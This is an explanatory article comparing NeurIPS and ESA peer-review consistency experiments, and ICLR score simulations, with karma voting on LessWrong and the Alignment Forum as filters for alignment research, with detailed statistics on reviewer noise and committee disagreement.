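# Forum Voting and Peer Review as Filters for Alignment Research: What Consistency Experiments Show

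## How conference review and forum karma each select work

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Much of it reaches readers through one of two filters, conference review or forum voting, and many authors use both. At large machine-learning conferences, a few appointed reviewers judge each paper and the organisers accept about a quarter. Authors also post on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality that has long carried writing on AI, and on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers of both sites vote posts up and down.

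Conference review and forum karma both make mistakes, some of them by chance. NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine-learning conference, measured how much chance affected its decisions in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two independent committees. No forum has tried the equivalent with votes, so a comparison has to start with how the two procedures work and a few terms for the ways they can go wrong.

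### A paper at NeurIPS

In 2025 the NeurIPS main track received 21,575 papers and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The track had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs who each handled a batch of papers, and 199 senior area chairs who oversaw the area chairs. A small team of program chairs ran the whole process.

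Authors submit up to nine pages of text with their names removed. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, and software assigns papers partly based on those bids. In 2025 the chairs relied less on bids because they had evidence that some participants were acting in bad faith. They suspect that this change also added noise.

Three reviews per paper is the usual minimum. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when authors first saw their reviews. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service shared by the computational-linguistics conferences, also counts three reviews and one chair's summary as a complete set (*ARR Area Chair Guidelines*).

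Under the current NeurIPS handbook (2026), a reviewer writes an assessment and scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. The area chair then tells the authors, in a short first meta-review, which points could still change the outcome. This early meta-review was new in 2026.

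Authors can then respond to the reviews. In the 2026 calendar, which NeurIPS (2026) published for a sister track on the same timetable, reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews, and authors saw them on 22 July. Authors had five days to respond, in at most 10,000 characters per review, and could not revise the paper. Authors, reviewers and the area chair could discuss the paper for the next week, and the reviewers and area chair continued without the authors for another week. Reviewers may change their scores during this time.

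NeurIPS tells area chairs to weigh reviewers' comments more than their scores, and to justify overruling a unanimous panel as thoroughly as they would a full review. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the program chairs told area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". The 2025 chairs report that area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, often successfully, and that some high-scoring papers were rejected because area chairs found serious faults after the authors' reply. Authors couldn't answer these late objections because another round would have taken weeks that the schedule didn't allow. Senior area chairs and program chairs then try to hold the decisions to one standard. In 11 cases, the chairs reversed a decision because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer of other papers.

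### A post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

An established author can publish a post on LessWrong and start receiving votes within minutes, without the wait of conference review. Moderators look over new posts and check those from new users more closely. Anyone with an account can vote at any time, but nobody has to. LessWrong's FAQ describes an upvote as "I want to see more of this" and a downvote as the opposite, which is a looser standard than whether the work is sound. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, but posts don't, so a reader who finds a post's argument valuable but wrong has to express both opinions in one vote.

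The sum of the votes is the post's karma, and it appears beside the post for everyone to see. A user's own karma is the total that their posts and comments have collected, and it sets how much their votes count. Each voter can also choose between a normal vote and a strong one, which takes a longer press of the button. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024, gives these weights:

| Voter's karma, at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
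|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Vote weight grows much more slowly than karma. A user with 100,000 karma has a hundred times the karma of a user with 1,000, but their strong vote counts only about twice as much. The gap between strong and normal votes is wider. If ten newcomers each give a post a normal upvote and one user with 25,000 karma gives it a strong downvote, its karma from those eleven votes is zero, though hovering over the number shows how many votes were cast. LessWrong defends the weighting as a way to give people who have earned the community's trust more influence than new users. In the discussion under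 LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, one user recalls that the weighting was also meant to keep a rush of newcomers from swamping the site and its culture.

Karma then affects who reads the post next. The front page ranks recent posts with a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers. Posts drop as they age, but a high score keeps them near the top for longer. Moderators also decide which posts are eligible for the front page by default, and they pick about three posts a week for a "curated" list, which had more than 30,000 email subscribers as of January 2025.

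The LessWrong team launched the narrower Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers in the field, using the same code and database as LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Others could submit work and wait up to three days for a decision, or post it on LessWrong, where a member might promote it. The founders presented the forum as an alternative to journals and conferences, and listed a "distributed rating of quality", which they described as peer review, as one of its merits.

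Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, which displays both its ordinary karma and, next to an omega sign, its Alignment Forum karma. The Alignment Forum displays only the latter. A vote from someone with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both scores, so the two scores are not independent.

Many alignment posts also appear on a third site, the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Some of these posts are crossposts, meaning the same text is published on two forums with a separate karma count on each. For years the EA Forum ran on software developed jointly with LessWrong, and its *Vote strength* has the same table of weights. Etherington (2026) announced in *EA Forum Update* that the forum was moving to a new codebase, citing slow development and a team of less than one full-time engineer.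 A commenter on *EA Forum Update* reported an error in the crossposting tool and, with an AI model's help, traced it to the migration.

### Where the procedures differ

NeurIPS assigns papers to reviewers, who must review them whether or not they find them interesting, and the conference can penalize those who don't. Forum voters choose what to read and how much of it, and they don't have to vote. A dull conference paper therefore still gets its three reviews, while a dull post may get almost no votes, and the votes any post does receive come from people attracted by its title or author. *Improving on the Karma System*, a 2021 LessWrong post, argues that readers who skim and vote on everything end up with far more influence than those who vote only after careful thought.

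Conference reviewers also form a first opinion in private. NeurIPS asks them to read the other reviews when the discussion opens, after they have submitted their own. Forum voters, by contrast, can see a post's karma total before they start reading it.

NeurIPS must accept or reject each paper by a fixed date. Karma voting stays open indefinitely, although LessWrong users do revisit older posts in a yearly vote called the LessWrong Review. A post's karma also depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it. Comparing a forum's verdicts with a conference's therefore requires a cut-off, such as treating the top quarter of a month's posts as "accepted", and the result depends somewhat on where the cut-off is set.

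Finally, NeurIPS hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other, but reviewers may still learn who wrote a paper, because authors can post a preprint under their own names and reviewers promise only not to look for it. A forum post shows its author's username from the start. Many usernames are pseudonyms, but readers recognize them and can see the author's karma by hovering over the name. A post's high score may therefore partly reflect its author's earlier writing.

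### Noise, shared error and herding

At NeurIPS, *repeatability* is the extent to which a second committee, drawn from the same pool of reviewers and unaware of the first, would reach the same verdicts. If the second committee would reject many of the papers that the first accepted, repeatability is low. Beygelzimer and colleagues call this kind of test a noise audit. The forum equivalent would be to show a post to new readers who had never seen it or its score.

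*Accuracy* is how closely the verdicts match the real merit of the work. For example, a committee might accept a paper reporting a training method that stops a model from deceiving its users. If other researchers find two years later that the method only taught the model to deceive less visibly, the decision was inaccurate, no matter how many other committees would have made the same one. Nobody can observe merit directly, so studies of accuracy use proxies such as later citations.

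Individual scores go astray for two reasons that behave very differently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, returned to the 2014 conference, which they had chaired, and modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the part of the score that all reviewers would share, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε* is that reviewer's personal opinion of that particular paper. Together, *b* and *ε* make up *individual noise*. If a paper deserves a 5 and three reviewers give it 4, 5 and 6, their average is right even though two of them are off. In general, the average varies less as more independent reviewers score the paper.

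Cortes and Lawrence call *f* the objective quality of the paper. The name is slightly too strong, because *f* would also include any prejudice common to all the reviewers. No arithmetic on the scores could separate this *shared error* from merit. If everyone in the pool distrusts the paper's topic and takes off two points, the scores become 2, 3 and 4, and adding thirty more reviewers from the same pool will leave the average near 3. The organisers of NeurIPS believe that something like this happens, and their handbook warns area chairs that papers on unfashionable subjects are often treated unfairly, which favours papers on more mainstream approaches.

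*Herding* requires judges to see what earlier judges did. Imagine two identical copies of a post, each with its own audience, where the first voter adds nine points to one copy and the first voter on the other takes nine away. If the displayed score sways later readers even slightly, the two scores drift apart, and more votes do not correct this because each new vote depends on the old ones. Ranking by karma can have a similar effect even if the score sways nobody, since fewer people will see the lower-ranked copy. *Improving on the Karma System* suggests that a high score draws further upvotes independently of ranking, but offers no measurements. Some LessWrong users describe the opposite habit of voting a post down because its total looks too high, which would pull the scores back together. Conference reviewers can also herd once discussion starts and they read each other's scores.

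Committees can agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers by counting their references. Agreement between committees therefore proves much less than disagreement, which proves that there are errors somewhere. They also argue that if a filter is bound to make errors, some variation in them may be good, because it could stop one type of paper from being rejected every time.

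Weighted karma gives established users heavier votes. This probably makes scores more repeatable, because the same people hold much of the voting weight from month to month and a sudden crowd of newcomers has less influence. Its effect on accuracy depends on how well the established users judge, and they earned their weight from the votes of earlier readers, who may have had the same tastes.

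## The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS ran a *duplicate experiment* on about a tenth of its submissions. In both, a *committee* was the group of reviewers and chairs who decided whether to accept one copy of a paper.

### Splitting the whole conference in 2014

In 2014, the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the conference's reviewing body in two and had both halves review 170 papers drawn at random from the 1,678 submissions. Each of the other papers went to only one half. Cortes and Lawrence assigned the 1,474 reviewers at random but divided the 92 area chairs by hand so that each half had experts in every field.

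At least three reviewers and an area chair handled each copy, and reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10. Authors knew whether their paper was in the experiment, because they had to reply to two sets of reviews. After discussion, the area chairs settled the decisions in video calls with the program chairs. NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, so no paper was rejected because of the experiment.

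The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but the area chairs did. Cortes and Lawrence told the chairs to give these papers no special treatment, but concede that some chairs may have been slightly generous anyway. The two committees accepted duplicated papers in 87 of 340 decisions (25.6%), while the conference accepted 23.1% of the other submissions. This difference could easily be due to chance.

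### Splitting each paper's reviewers in 2021

By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122, and that year's program chairs wanted to know whether decisions had become noisier. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report that they again chose a tenth of the papers at random but divided the reviewing differently. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each of these papers, duplicated the paper, and randomly split the area chairs and reviewers between the two copies.

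Every duplicated paper therefore had its own pair of committees. In 2014, if one half of the reviewing body had been harsher, it would have affected the results for all 170 papers. The halves accepted 43 and 44 papers, so there is no sign that this happened. With a fresh split for each paper, such differences tend to cancel out.

The 2021 chairs also closed the gap in secrecy by telling none of the committees about the experiment. The two area chairs for a duplicated paper answered to different senior area chairs, and anyone recruited late to review one copy was automatically barred from reviewing the other. The authors learned of the experiment just before the first reviews came out, and the chairs asked them to answer each set of reviews independently and keep the experiment confidential. At that point 8,765 submissions were still under review, 882 of them duplicated.

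NeurIPS again accepted any paper that either committee recommended, but this time only if nobody had found a "fatal flaw". This rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected because of such a flaw. For two more papers, the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal, so they jointly set conditions for acceptance, and both papers were eventually accepted.

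### The results

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee only | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement rate if decided by lot | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Flip rate | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Flip rate if decided by lot | 75% | 77.3% |
| Correlation of the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

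The 2014 total is 166 because four of the 170 papers dropped out. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew.

The *disagreement rate* is the share of all duplicated papers that one committee accepted and the other rejected. To tell whether 23% is a lot, it helps to know what pure luck would produce, which is the *random baseline*. Suppose both committees accept papers by lot, each with probability *a*. The chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on a share

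2*a*(1 − *a*)

of the papers. An acceptance rate of 25% gives 37.5%, the baseline that Cortes and Lawrence used for 2014. The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, which gives 35.1%. Real committees therefore disagreed about a third less often than a lottery would have: 31% less in 2014 and 35% less in 2021.

The *flip rate* is the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected. In 2021 the two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers. Of these 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected. Random selection would have produced a flip rate of 77.3%. Rejections were much more consistent. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted only 14.9% in 2021 and 17.5% in 2014.

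### Why 23% and 50% describe the same data

Take 100 submissions and apply the 2021 proportions. Both committees accept 11 papers, neither accepts 66, and they split over the remaining 23. Each committee's list then has about 23 papers on it: the 11 they share, and about 12 that the other committee rejected. The committees disagree about 23 of the 100 submissions, and also about half of what each of them accepts. The 66 agreed rejections keep the first figure low, but they don't enter into the second. With *d* for the disagreement rate and *a* for the average acceptance rate,

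flip rate = *d* / 2*a*

and 0.230 / (2 × 0.227) is just over a half. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, uses the same identity to convert one measure into the other.

The two figures confused people from the start. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers and Lawrence predicted 20%, while the median guess on a public forecasting site was about 30%. The result, 25.9%, was within the range of these predictions. Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist who was at the conference, then explained in a guest blog post what it meant for the accepted papers. Most people he spoke to were surprised, because they had expected the committees to differ on about 30% of the accepted list.

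Price put the flip rate at about 57%. He didn't have the full table, so he assumed that each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers, or 37 or 38 of them. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, called the flip rate "arbitrariness" in a January 2015 post for Communications of the ACM and put it at about 60%. Both figures are too high because the committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, which makes the 43 disagreements a smaller share of the acceptances.

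Langford thought it notable that the flip rate was much closer to the lottery's than to zero. Cortes and Lawrence stress that the committees agreed on twice as many acceptances as they would have by lottery. Both descriptions are fair. Lawrence's *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* says the choice of measure depends on who is asking. An author about to submit may want the disagreement rate, whereas somebody looking at an accepted paper wants the flip rate. The flip rate is also the relevant measure for readers who use a conference or a karma score to decide what to read.

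Price also suggested a crude model in which reviewers reliably reject half of the submissions and a coin toss decides each of the rest. For 166 papers, this predicts that both committees would accept about 21, only one would accept 41 or 42, and neither would accept 104. The actual numbers were 22, 43 and 101. The model also fits the 2021 results if a coin toss decides 401 of the 882 papers. It then predicts about 100, 201 and 581, and the actual numbers were 99, 203 and 580.

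Price thought that some really good papers must have better than even odds of acceptance, and he showed that noisy scores, much as Cortes and Lawrence model them, could produce the observed disagreement, just as coin tosses could. So a table of yes-or-no decisions is not enough to determine whether committees toss coins or score papers noisily.

### How closely the scores agreed

Scores hold more information than decisions because two committees can rate a paper almost identically and still disagree on whether to accept it. In 2014, after the chairs adjusted each score for the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 (standard error 0.065). Beygelzimer and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.586 for 2021. In both years, one committee's average accounted for about a third of the variation in the other's (the square of the correlation).

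Slides about the 2025 conference on the NeurIPS website still cite the two experiments as evidence of the variance in peer review, and summarize the 2014 scores as "Little correlation between independent committees". That understates the correlation, which was 0.55. The reviewers agreed a good deal, though Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in individual scores to personal opinion.

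The 2014 committees agreed less about other qualities. Their judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated at only 0.27. The question allowed only two answers, and this coarser measure may explain part of the drop. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.39 between the committees, which might seem odd because confidence should depend on the reviewer rather than the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes any reviewer more confident.

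### A more selective conference is more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a small number for more prominent presentation as a "spotlight" or an "oral". In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers as spotlights or orals, and the other set chose 25. Three papers were on both lists, compared with about one if the lists had been chosen at random.

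The disagreement rate for these choices is only 48 in 882, or 5.4%, which looks far better than 23%. It is low because both sets of committees passed over nearly every paper. The flip rate is 48 out of 54, or 89%. The random baseline for the disagreement rate is also very low at this level of selectivity, at 5.9%, so the committees did about 8% better than chance. (The chairs' own report gives 3%, which doesn't match their counts.)

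Papers that one committee recommended as spotlights were no more likely than other accepted papers to be accepted by the other committee. The other committee rejected 26 of the 48 recommended spotlights (54%), compared with 50.6% of accepted papers in general. The sample is small, so the true rejection rate for spotlights may be somewhat lower.

Some of the disagreement about the top papers came from how the area chairs picked them, in addition to the noise in the reviews. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, read a graph in the 2023 paper as showing that the committees would have shared about a quarter of their top picks if they had taken the papers with the highest average scores. They actually shared about a tenth. The area chairs may have had good reasons for departing from the scores, such as which papers would make good talks, but their counterparts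 on the other committee did not share those reasons.

The 2021 chairs also worked out what would have happened if NeurIPS had accepted slightly fewer or slightly more papers. Area chairs had marked some posters as papers that could be "bumped down" and some rejections as papers that could be "bumped up". Rejecting the marked posters would have cut the committees' advantage over a lottery from 35% to 25%, while accepting the marked rejections would have left it at 35%. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference much more selective would make it much more arbitrary, but that accepting more papers might not make it any less arbitrary.

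Langford had expected the first part of this in 2015. He gave the extreme case of a conference that accepts only one paper, which a second committee would almost certainly not choose. Lawrence's explanation is that under a strict limit most submissions ought to be rejected, so there are many more chances to wrongly accept a paper than to wrongly reject one. Papers also vary continuously in quality, and the acceptance cutoff often falls at the level of quality where they are most concentrated.

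Selectivity affects the flip rate just as much when the judges are voters. Comparing the flip rate for the top 3% of a month's posts with the 50% for accepted papers would make the forum look noisier than the conference, even if both were equally good at telling better work from worse.

### What the committees disagreed about

To estimate how many of the 203 disagreements were serious, the 2021 chairs recounted them using the area chairs' notes on which decisions could have gone the other way. They counted a split as agreement if the committee that accepted the paper was willing to see it bumped down, or if one committee accepted it as a plain poster and the other rejected it but would have let it be bumped up. This removed roughly 60 of the 203 cases and lowered the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%.

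The 16% is not comparable to the 35.1% baseline, because a lottery would also look more consistent under such a forgiving count. The notes were not perfectly reliable either. Area chairs sometimes changed a decision late in the process without updating the note, and nine duplicated papers ended up with the contradictory label of rejections that could be bumped down. Even when a paper is borderline, acceptance and rejection are very different results for its author.

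After the conference had announced its decisions, the chairs let area chairs and senior area chairs see the other committee's reviews and discussion of the disputed papers, and asked them what they thought had happened. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In the multiple-choice answers:

- 48% said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement.
- 45% stood by their own committee's decision.
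- 7% thought the other committee had been right.

One area chair called the borderline cases "noise on the decision frontier". One committee might have been in a more generous mood, or more excited about the work. In other cases, experts disagreed about the value of a contribution or the seriousness of its limitations, and some of these papers had also divided reviewers within a committee.

There were also papers in which one committee found a significant problem that the other missed, such as a mistake in a proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. These cases differ from differences in taste, because the committee that missed the problem might well have changed its mind on hearing of it. The chairs don't report how many such cases there were.

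When two committees defended opposite decisions on the same paper, they can't both have been right. It's unclear how often this happened among the 45% who stood by their decisions, because both committees responded for only 18 papers. Some respondents may have found it hard to abandon an opinion they had already defended. Beygelzimer and colleagues add that those who replied may have been more diligent reviewers, which would make their confidence more reasonable.

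### How far to trust the figures

The 2014 flip rate comes from 87 acceptances. To estimate how far off it might be, Cortes and Lawrence sorted papers by whether both committees, one, or neither accepted them. They treated every combination of probabilities for these three outcomes as equally plausible, then updated on the counts of 22, 43 and 101. They conclude that a rerun would keep between 38% and 62% of the accepted papers (elsewhere they give the upper end as 64%). A lottery would keep about 25%, so luck alone can't explain the result.

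The larger 2021 experiment gives a more precise estimate. Huang calculates that a rerun would keep between 43% and 55% of the accepted papers. The 2021 chairs correctly reported no evidence that the conference's growth had made decisions more or less noisy, but the experiments would have missed quite a large change. For example, a drop from 60% of papers kept in 2014 to 45% in 2021 would fit within both intervals.

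Some authors in 2021 did not follow the instruction to treat the two sets of reviews alike. A few told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. This probably exaggerated the disagreement between committees, since a committee that receives no reply has less reason to raise a low score. It may also explain why committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated copies but 25.8% of the papers outside the experiment, a difference too large to be due to chance.

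The 23.0% disagreement rate counts all 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. Their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, usually when both copies were heading for rejection. Huang excludes them, which raises the rate to 26.6% (203 of 764 papers), with an interval from 23.6% to 29.8%. The flip rate does not change, because a withdrawn paper is on neither committee's list.

The 2021 disagreement rate of 26.6% is the better figure for comparing the two years, since the 2014 count also excludes papers that did not complete the process. On this basis, the committees accepted 26.2% of papers in both years. Random acceptance at that rate would produce 38.7% disagreement, but the actual rates were 25.9% in 2014 and 26.6% in 2021. For an author who wants to know the odds at submission, 23.0% may be more accurate, because most of the withdrawn papers would probably have been rejected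 by both committees.

### Duplicate experiments elsewhere

No computer-science venue appears to have run a duplicate-committee experiment since 2021. In October 2026, Huang called the two at NeurIPS the only direct measurements of how far decisions depend on the choice of reviewers, and Arbuzov and colleagues still relied on the same two a month later. However, Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, ran a small experiment of the same kind in 2018 at the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA).

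In *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*, Bast (2018) had two 12-person committees each review all 51 submissions to the conference's more practical track. She matched the committees for gender, seniority, continent and subject, and gave them the same detailed procedure. Each committee accepted 11 papers, 7 of which were accepted by both. The disagreement rate was 16% and the flip rate was 36%, both clearly lower than at NeurIPS, but a difference of one paper would move the flip rate by 9 points. Bast usually quotes an overlap of 58%, which would be the figure for 7 shared papers if each committee had accepted 12.

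The ESA committees agreed well on bad papers and poorly on excellent ones. One committee found 20 clear rejects and the other found 17, and neither considered accepting a paper that the other had clearly rejected. Nine papers were clear accepts for one of the committees, meaning that every reviewer gave the top score. The other committee rejected four of these and rated only two as clear accepts. If both committees had accepted only their top 10%, the overlap would have fallen to 40%. Spotlights and orals at NeurIPS showed the same pattern.

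Bast also compared the committees' rankings at each stage, leaving out papers that neither had considered accepting. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the similarity was 0.46 before any discussion and 0.63 after the reviewers of each paper had discussed it. After a final round, in which the committees compared the remaining papers and voted, it was 0.58. Because the two committees had no contact, the rise during discussion seems to have come from something reviewers noticed about the papers themselves, and not merely from giving way to whoever spoke first. At NeurIPS in 2014, the correlation between the committees' scores also rose during discussion, after falling as the late reviews came in, although the uncertainty there is large.

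In *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, published in Communications of the ACM, Bast argues that reviewing is probably noisier at larger conferences than at her own, ESA, because ESA has a fairly close-knit community and she made unusual efforts to get every committee member to answer in discussions.

More recent tests of consistency have mostly concerned AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) had language models rate papers, counted the top quarter as accepted, and compared the decisions of different models and of two runs of the same model. The models disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees, which disagreed on 23% of papers. But two runs of one model are hardly independent, since they share the same biases. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) compares a GPT-based ranking with human decisions at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The ranking accepted 41% of the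 papers that human reviewers had accepted in 2024. This is close to the NeurIPS result from 2021, when one committee accepted 48% of the papers the other had accepted. But the ICLR figure measures agreement between a model and people, so it doesn't show how far a second group of people would have agreed with the first.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has also experimented on its reviewers. According to its *LLM Policy*, chairs may randomly assign some reviewers to one of two sets of rules on using AI, to compare the outcomes. This can show whether the rules affect scores, but two committees do not decide on the same paper.

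Huang points out that a duplicate experiment means reviewing hundreds of papers twice. Bast dismisses this objection, arguing that the extra work would be negligible if a different conference ran the experiment from time to time. Estimates for NeurIPS support her. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that NeurIPS 2026, with 30,709 submissions, took about 184,000 hours of reviewing, at two hours per review. A second set of three reviews for 882 papers would add about 5,300 hours, or 3%. The conference has more than tripled in size since it last ran the experiment in 2021.

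## Estimates of reviewer noise from ordinary review records

Duplicate experiments are rare, but every conference keeps its reviewers' scores. A statistician can estimate how noisy a single review is by comparing the scores different reviewers gave the same paper, and then simulate a second committee instead of recruiting one. This method can be checked against the real committees in the two NeurIPS experiments. In both, the simulated committees agreed with each other more than the real ones did.

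### Separating the paper from the reviewer

The method began as a way to correct for harsh and generous reviewers. Lawrence's *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) traces it to 2002, when John Platt, an area chair at NIPS (now NeurIPS), built a model that estimated each reviewer's harshness and adjusted the scores. In 2014, area chairs saw the adjusted scores next to the originals.

Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's harshness and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Most reviewers scored about four papers, far too few to work out all three parts for every review. They therefore assume that each part follows a bell curve and estimate only how widely it varies.

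This is possible because some reviews share a paper and others share a reviewer. Two scores for the same paper both reflect its quality, so the more closely such scores rise and fall together, the more quality must vary between papers. Two scores from the same reviewer both reflect that person's harshness, so the variance in harshness can be estimated in the same way. The remaining variance is personal opinion.

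The fitted variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for personal opinion. After the adjustment for harshness, quality and opinion account for almost equal shares of the variation, so Cortes and Lawrence describe reviewing as about 50% subjective. If harshness also counts as noise, quality's share is 46%. The 2013 organisers had tried adding reviewers' stated confidence to a nearly identical model, but *reviewer calibration for nips* reports that this did not improve the model's predictions of held-back scores.

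During the conference, Cortes and Lawrence used the model to draw 1,000 random sets of scores consistent with the reviews, and counted how often each paper scored high enough to be accepted. Papers with a 10% to 90% chance of acceptance formed a grey area, which the chairs expected to debate most.

Later, they used the 50% figure to simulate whole conferences. In the simulation, two committees scored the same 100,000 papers, with each score made up of equal parts quality and opinion, and each committee accepted its highest-scoring papers. At the 2014 acceptance rate of 23%, the simulation predicts that a second committee would accept 61% to 63% of the papers that the first accepted. The real committees kept about 50%. With only 166 papers, chance could just about explain a gap of that size in the decisions.

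### Committees agreed less than their reviewers did

The scores show the same problem more clearly. Averaging three reviews cuts the variance of personal opinion to a third but leaves the variance of quality as it was. Two committees have only the quality in common, so their average scores should have a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75

The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065, so the prediction is about three standard errors too high. The adjustment for harshness doesn't explain the gap, because without it the model still predicts 0.72, while the unadjusted averages correlated at 0.54.

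The low correlation also explains why the committees accepted so few of the same papers. If average scores follow bell curves and each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, the two lists share over 60% of their papers at a correlation of 0.75 and about half at 0.55. The simulation therefore went wrong by overestimating how well the committees' scores would agree, and we need not assume that the chairs added much randomness when they turned scores into decisions.

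Reviewers agreed with colleagues on their own committee more than with reviewers on the other one. Huang found a similar gap when estimating noise at ICLR and suggests that discussion may be the cause. Suppose three reviewers start with scores of 4, 5 and 9, discuss the paper, and finish with 5, 6 and 7. The average is still 6, but the scores are much closer together. Fitting a model to the final scores would attribute this agreement to the paper's quality, even though a second committee might have settled on 4. Cortes and Lawrence used scores from 6 September 2014, a week after the chairs' last calls about decisions.

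We can estimate how much convergence this explanation needs. If every reviewer moves the same fraction of the way towards the committee's average during discussion, that fraction has to be about a quarter to make committees' scores look as if they should correlate at 0.75 when they really correlate at 0.55. If the true correlation were one standard error higher, a fifth would be enough.

Reviewers don't seem to move that far. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, examined 13,674 reviews and found that scores changed very little after the authors' replies, or at any other stage. A study that Huang cites found that disagreement between ICLR reviewers fell by 9% to 10% after the authors replied. Neither result is from 2014, and reviewers may have behaved differently that year, but discussion probably explains only part of the gap. Reviewers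 on the same committee also share an area chair. If area chairs tend to choose reviewers with similar outlooks, those reviewers would agree unusually well even without discussion.

### Nine years of ICLR reviews

ICLR publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview, including those of rejected papers. Huang used 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers, submitted between 2017 and 2025, to build a more elaborate version of the 2014 simulation.

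The first step again separates quality from noise. ICLR changed its scoring scale from ten points to four in 2020, back to ten in 2021, and then to six. Huang therefore assumes that reviewers have a continuous opinion of each paper and round it to one of the available grades. He estimates where one grade ends and the next begins for each year. The data don't identify reviewers, so differences in their harshness count as noise. Quality's estimated share of the variation was highest in 2017, at 58%, and lowest in 2021, at 38%. In the other years it was between 41% and 48%, close to the 46% for NeurIPS in 2014.

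The second step predicts the area chair's decision from the average and spread of a paper's review scores. Among papers with the same average, those with a wider spread were slightly less likely to be accepted. Finally, Huang simulates two new committees for each paper and counts how often they disagree. With the number of reviewers ICLR used (three per paper until 2020 and four from 2021), the disagreement rate was between 20% and 25%, depending on the year.

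This is close to the 26.6% for NeurIPS in 2021, which also leaves out withdrawn papers, but a lottery would produce different rates of disagreement at the two conferences. From 2022 to 2025, ICLR accepted around 40% of the papers that reached a decision, and a lottery at that rate would produce 48% disagreement. The simulated ICLR committees disagreed about half as often as that, while the real NeurIPS committees disagreed about two-thirds as often as a lottery at NeurIPS's acceptance rate. Both figures can be right only if ICLR's reviewing is much more consistent than NeurIPS's.

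Huang checked the method by taking the model fitted to ICLR's 2021 reviews, setting its acceptance rate to match NeurIPS's, and comparing the results with the NeurIPS experiment of the same year:

| | Real committees | Simulated, three reviewers | Simulated, four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 26.6% | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| Accepted papers kept | 49.4% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| Correlation of average scores | 0.586 | 0.603 | 0.669 |

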